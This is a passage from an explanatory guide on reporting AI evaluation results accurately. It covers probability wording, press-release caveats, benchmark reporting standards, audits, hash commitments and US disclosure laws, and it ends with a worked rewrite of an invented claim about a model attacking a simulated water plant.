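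An American intelligence analyst would call a 60% chance "likely", but the IPCC would call it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's ranges also overlap one another. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists two more ranges for "likely", 66 to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority and 60 to 90% at NATO. Readers also interpret the same phrase differently. In *Words or Numbers?* (2025), an experiment with the IPCC's phrases, people translated them into such different numbers that the researchers focused on the people whose reading matched the intended figure.

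A glossary at the back of a report does little to help readers understand its probability terms. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which readers clicked on a link to a table of such terms only one time in eight. In their own study, Wintle's team gave 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what probabilities the phrases meant. One group saw only the words, a second could open a table of the official ranges, a third could hover over a phrase to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". On average, readers' ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% with words alone and 66% with brackets. The table and the pop-up made little difference.

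That measure penalised readers who were more precise than the scale. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60 to 75% scored only 60%, although the whole answer was inside the official range. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, rescored the answers without the penalty. Agreement was then 51% for words alone, about 60% for the table and the pop-up, and 82% for brackets. Brackets were the best format on either measure, though agreement of only 82% is a little surprising, since those readers had the official range in front of them.

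The number should also come before the word. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which "unlikely" made people think of outcomes at or beyond the extreme end of the range, even when it was followed by "20% chance" in brackets. Putting the number first removed this effect, so "a 20% chance (unlikely)" is the safer form.

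These experiments tested whether readers understood what the writer meant, not whether the writer was right. A range in brackets can still make a guess look like a measurement. ODNI addresses this by separating the likelihood of an event from confidence in the evidence for that estimate, and it bars analysts from stating both in the same sentence. An evaluator could write: "There is a 55 to 80% chance (likely) that the model can do this. Our confidence is low, because we ran only ten attempts."

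When the evidence doesn't support any odds, Kent's rule was to write "possible" without an adjective. "We cannot rule it out" in a system card is a statement of this kind, and changing it to "a serious possibility" would inflate it. For a measured success rate, the writer can give the count instead of a phrase from a probability scale.

The drawbacks are mostly in style and speed. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought his phrases gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up trying to get everyone to adopt them. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief calls the current American scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and argues that analysts seldom use it, partly because much of their best work is delivered by phone or email.

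Stating uncertainty seems to reduce trust less than officials fear. In the five experiments in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, it lowered people's trust in a figure only slightly. Readers didn't notice any uncertainty in words such as "about" and "estimated". *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes more mixed results, including a study in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number.

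### Whether careful wording costs coverage

A press officer might still worry that nobody will report a cautious claim. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested that worry in a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*. Several researchers from the 2014 press release study helped run it. Nine British press offices sent the team 312 releases about health research shortly before publishing them, and the team randomly assigned each release to one of four groups.

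| Group | Releases | Change the researchers suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 89 | An irrelevant synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage" |
| Claim alignment | 64 | "May increase" or "is associated with" for correlations; "increases" or "can increase" for experiments |
| Causality statement | 79 | A sentence on whether this kind of study can show cause and effect |
| Both | 80 | Both of the last two changes |

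The press offices could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. Two researchers then coded 2,257 news stories without knowing which group each release was in.

Claim alignment had no detectable effect on coverage, which 55% of releases received with or without the suggestion. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.7 to 1.3, so the true rate for the aligned releases could be from about 46% to 61%.

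The randomised intervention had a small effect on the news. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had suggested aligning the press release with the evidence, and in 52% when they hadn't. The stories' main claims and explicit caveats did not differ significantly between the two groups. One reason is that the two sets of releases ended up almost the same. Press offices rejected many of the suggestions and had already become more cautious, a trend that *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* also reports. Among releases about correlations, 76% of headlines were cautious with the intervention and 70% without it.

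Adams and colleagues also compared releases by their final text. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did, and 32% when it didn't. A caveat about causation appeared in 20% of stories if the release included one and in under 1% if it didn't. These differences are much larger, but this comparison wasn't randomised, and reporters may have treated some studies more carefully for other reasons.

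Even in this more favourable comparison, four stories in five dropped the separate caveat. A writer should therefore put the most important qualifier inside the main claim, where it is harder to remove. "The model solved 6 of 20 tasks" is safer than "the model can solve these tasks" followed by a sentence about reliability. This is an inference from health news, and the press offices in the trial belonged to universities, journals and funders, not to companies selling AI models.

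### What a test report needs to contain

A briefer can pass on only the qualifiers that the developer has published. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report scores a full point, half a point or zero on each criterion.

| Group | Examples of what the report must state |
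|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Who might misuse the ability, what score would rule it in or out, and a sample question |
| Test construction | How many questions there were, and who or what marked the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, which safeguards were on, and the prompts and tools |
| Performance | The scores, the error range and the number of runs |
| Baseline | How well people did, who they were and what help they had |
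| Interpretation | The conclusion, what result would have changed it, and any notable disagreement |

The information has to be in the report itself, since few readers will look up the paper behind each benchmark. Developers may leave out dangerous details if an independent body sees those details and vouches for them. McCaslin and colleagues drafted sample answers and found that many criteria took only a few sentences, so the reporting should not take much staff time. A full account of elicitation is riskier, because it could help attackers or competitors.

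*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. None of the three included a sample question, full details of elicitation or the evidence that would have changed its conclusion. All three assessors had helped write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before it existed, so the scores are a poor guide to reporting in late 2026.

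Two of the omissions made models look weaker than they were. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress, but it had used an easier version with one correct answer per question. On the version that asks for every correct answer, SecureBio, which developed the test, found that o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

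*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that collects published results for all kinds of benchmarks and shows readers what is missing. It indicates whether anyone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. A summary view explains the gaps in plain language for policymakers.

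In a collection of about 102,000 results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Documentation for the median benchmark was 10.7% complete, but that figure probably understates how much has been published. The software had matching documentation records for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and a field may be empty because the software didn't find published information.

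A complete form can still describe a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet their standard even if its tests are "highly flawed", and Reuel and colleagues note that their completeness score measures "adequacy not rigor". NASA's officials could have filled in most of these fields for their "safety factor of three". The Stanford brief's three steps are more useful than a checklist for judging validity, which is whether a test supports the claim.

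### Outside checks and sealed evidence

Someone outside the company has to see the evidence to find out whether a completed form is true. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such checks. At the first, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. An auditor's conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it.

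The phrase "independently verified" leaves out too much to be useful, so a briefer should add who checked the claim, when, what they could see, and whether the company could have blocked publication. The briefer should also include the checker's reasoning. For example, METR agreed with Anthropic's low risk rating mainly because of the models' limits. Government institutes don't need a developer's fees, but Britain's still depends on developers' goodwill for access.

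A company that has to keep evidence secret for a while can commit to it in advance by publishing a cryptographic hash of it, as Anthropic did in April 2026 for its reports on unpatched software flaws. Doing this carefully takes four steps.

1. The company writes up the result and adds a long random string to the file.
2. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces a code of 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
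3. It publishes the code on a known date.
4. When the need for secrecy ends, it publishes the file, and anyone can recompute the code and compare.

The random string stops an outsider from guessing the claim by hashing a few thousand sentences of the form "P-256 can be broken in 2^80 steps" until one matches.

A match proves that the company had the file by that date, but not that the file is correct. A company could also commit to two contradictory predictions and later open only the one that came true. It can remove this suspicion by publishing a numbered list of all its commitments, with a date for opening each. The same method could fill one of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found. A developer that doesn't want to reveal a danger threshold before a test could publish the threshold's hash first, then reveal the threshold with the results, so that outsiders could see that it hadn't changed.

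### What the law requires

Most legal duties to describe AI accurately are new, and several had not taken effect by early December 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the dates for New York, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives those for Illinois.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
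| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, and make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |
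| Federal securities law | In force | Make no materially false or misleading statement to investors |

California's SB 53 bans AI developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, such as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The ban covers both understating and exaggerating that risk, but it doesn't cover calling a chatbot a "PhD-level expert". The law also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, which could protect an executive who repeats a bad summary from staff.

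The act's whistleblower protection is narrow too. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. A researcher who reports that an error range has disappeared from a board paper would often have no protection. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, which is more useful to that researcher, and must normally share its reports with directors every quarter. New York's general labour law protects a wider range of workers, including former employees, but it also favours reports to supervisors and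 public bodies.

Securities law covers ordinary capability claims if they would matter to an investor. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over pure silence but can sue over half-truths. So a listed company may sometimes say nothing about a test, but it takes a risk if it quotes the success rate and leaves out that people helped the system. In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, had misled investors by claiming that its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, when people had stepped in on most of them.

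The anti-fraud rule also applies when an unlisted company sells shares. Forecasts and vague praise are harder to challenge, because listed companies have a safe harbour for predictions that come with meaningful warnings, and courts often dismiss vague praise as sales talk. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, but a safety problem that investors would ignore may not count as such fraud.

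### A worked rewrite

Suppose a legislative aide writes this sentence in a briefing:

> AI can now shut down a water plant without human help, and government testers have confirmed it.

In this invented case, a government institute tested a new model in October. The testers switched off its safeguards, gave it a staff password and told it to take over a simulated water plant that ran on 14 machines and had no defenders. The model took control of the pumps in 6 of 20 attempts, while its predecessor had failed all 20. The institute stopped each attempt after $500 of computing, when the success rate was still rising with the budget. Its staff also estimated the probability of a similar attack on a defended plant by the end of 2027.

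A corrected version in one sentence could read:

> In October, a new AI model took control of a simulated, undefended water plant in 6 of 20 government tests, after testers gave it a staff password.

With room for a paragraph, the aide could write:

> In October, government testers told a new AI model to take over a simulated water plant and gave it a staff password. It took control of the pumps in 6 of 20 attempts, while the previous model failed all 20. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from about 10% to 50%. The plant had no defenders and the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, so the result doesn't show that a member of the public could attack a real plant. It may also understate the model's ability, because the success rate was still rising when each attempt reached its $500 limit. The testers think it is unlikely (a 20 to 45% chance) that a model will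 take over a typical defended plant by the end of 2027. They have low confidence in this estimate, because nobody has tested a defended plant.

To decide what to keep, the aide can ask whether a legislator who learned of the omission later would feel misled.

| Qualifier | One sentence | Paragraph | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 attempts | Keep | Keep | "Took control" alone sounds reliable |
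| Simulated and undefended | Keep | Keep | Readers would otherwise picture a real plant |
| Staff password | Keep | Keep | A real attacker would have to get one first |
| Previous model's 0 of 20 | Drop | Keep | It shows the speed of change, which the short version doesn't mention |
| Range of 10% to 50% | Drop | Keep | "6 of 20" already reveals a small sample |
| Safeguards off | Drop | Keep | It matters most for rules about public products |
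| $500 limit | Drop | Keep | It guards against reading the result as the model's best |
| 14 machines | Drop | Drop | No decision is likely to depend on it |

The choice depends on what the legislators are deciding. If the bill concerns chatbots on sale to the public, "with its safeguards off" belongs in the short version too.

The aide could also overcorrect by writing that the model failed 70% of the time against a toy target. That is accurate about the failures but leaves out the improvement. If the two models were equally able, a gap as large as 6 successes to none would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Either version should link to the institute's report and give its date, so the next person who shortens the claim can work from the original.
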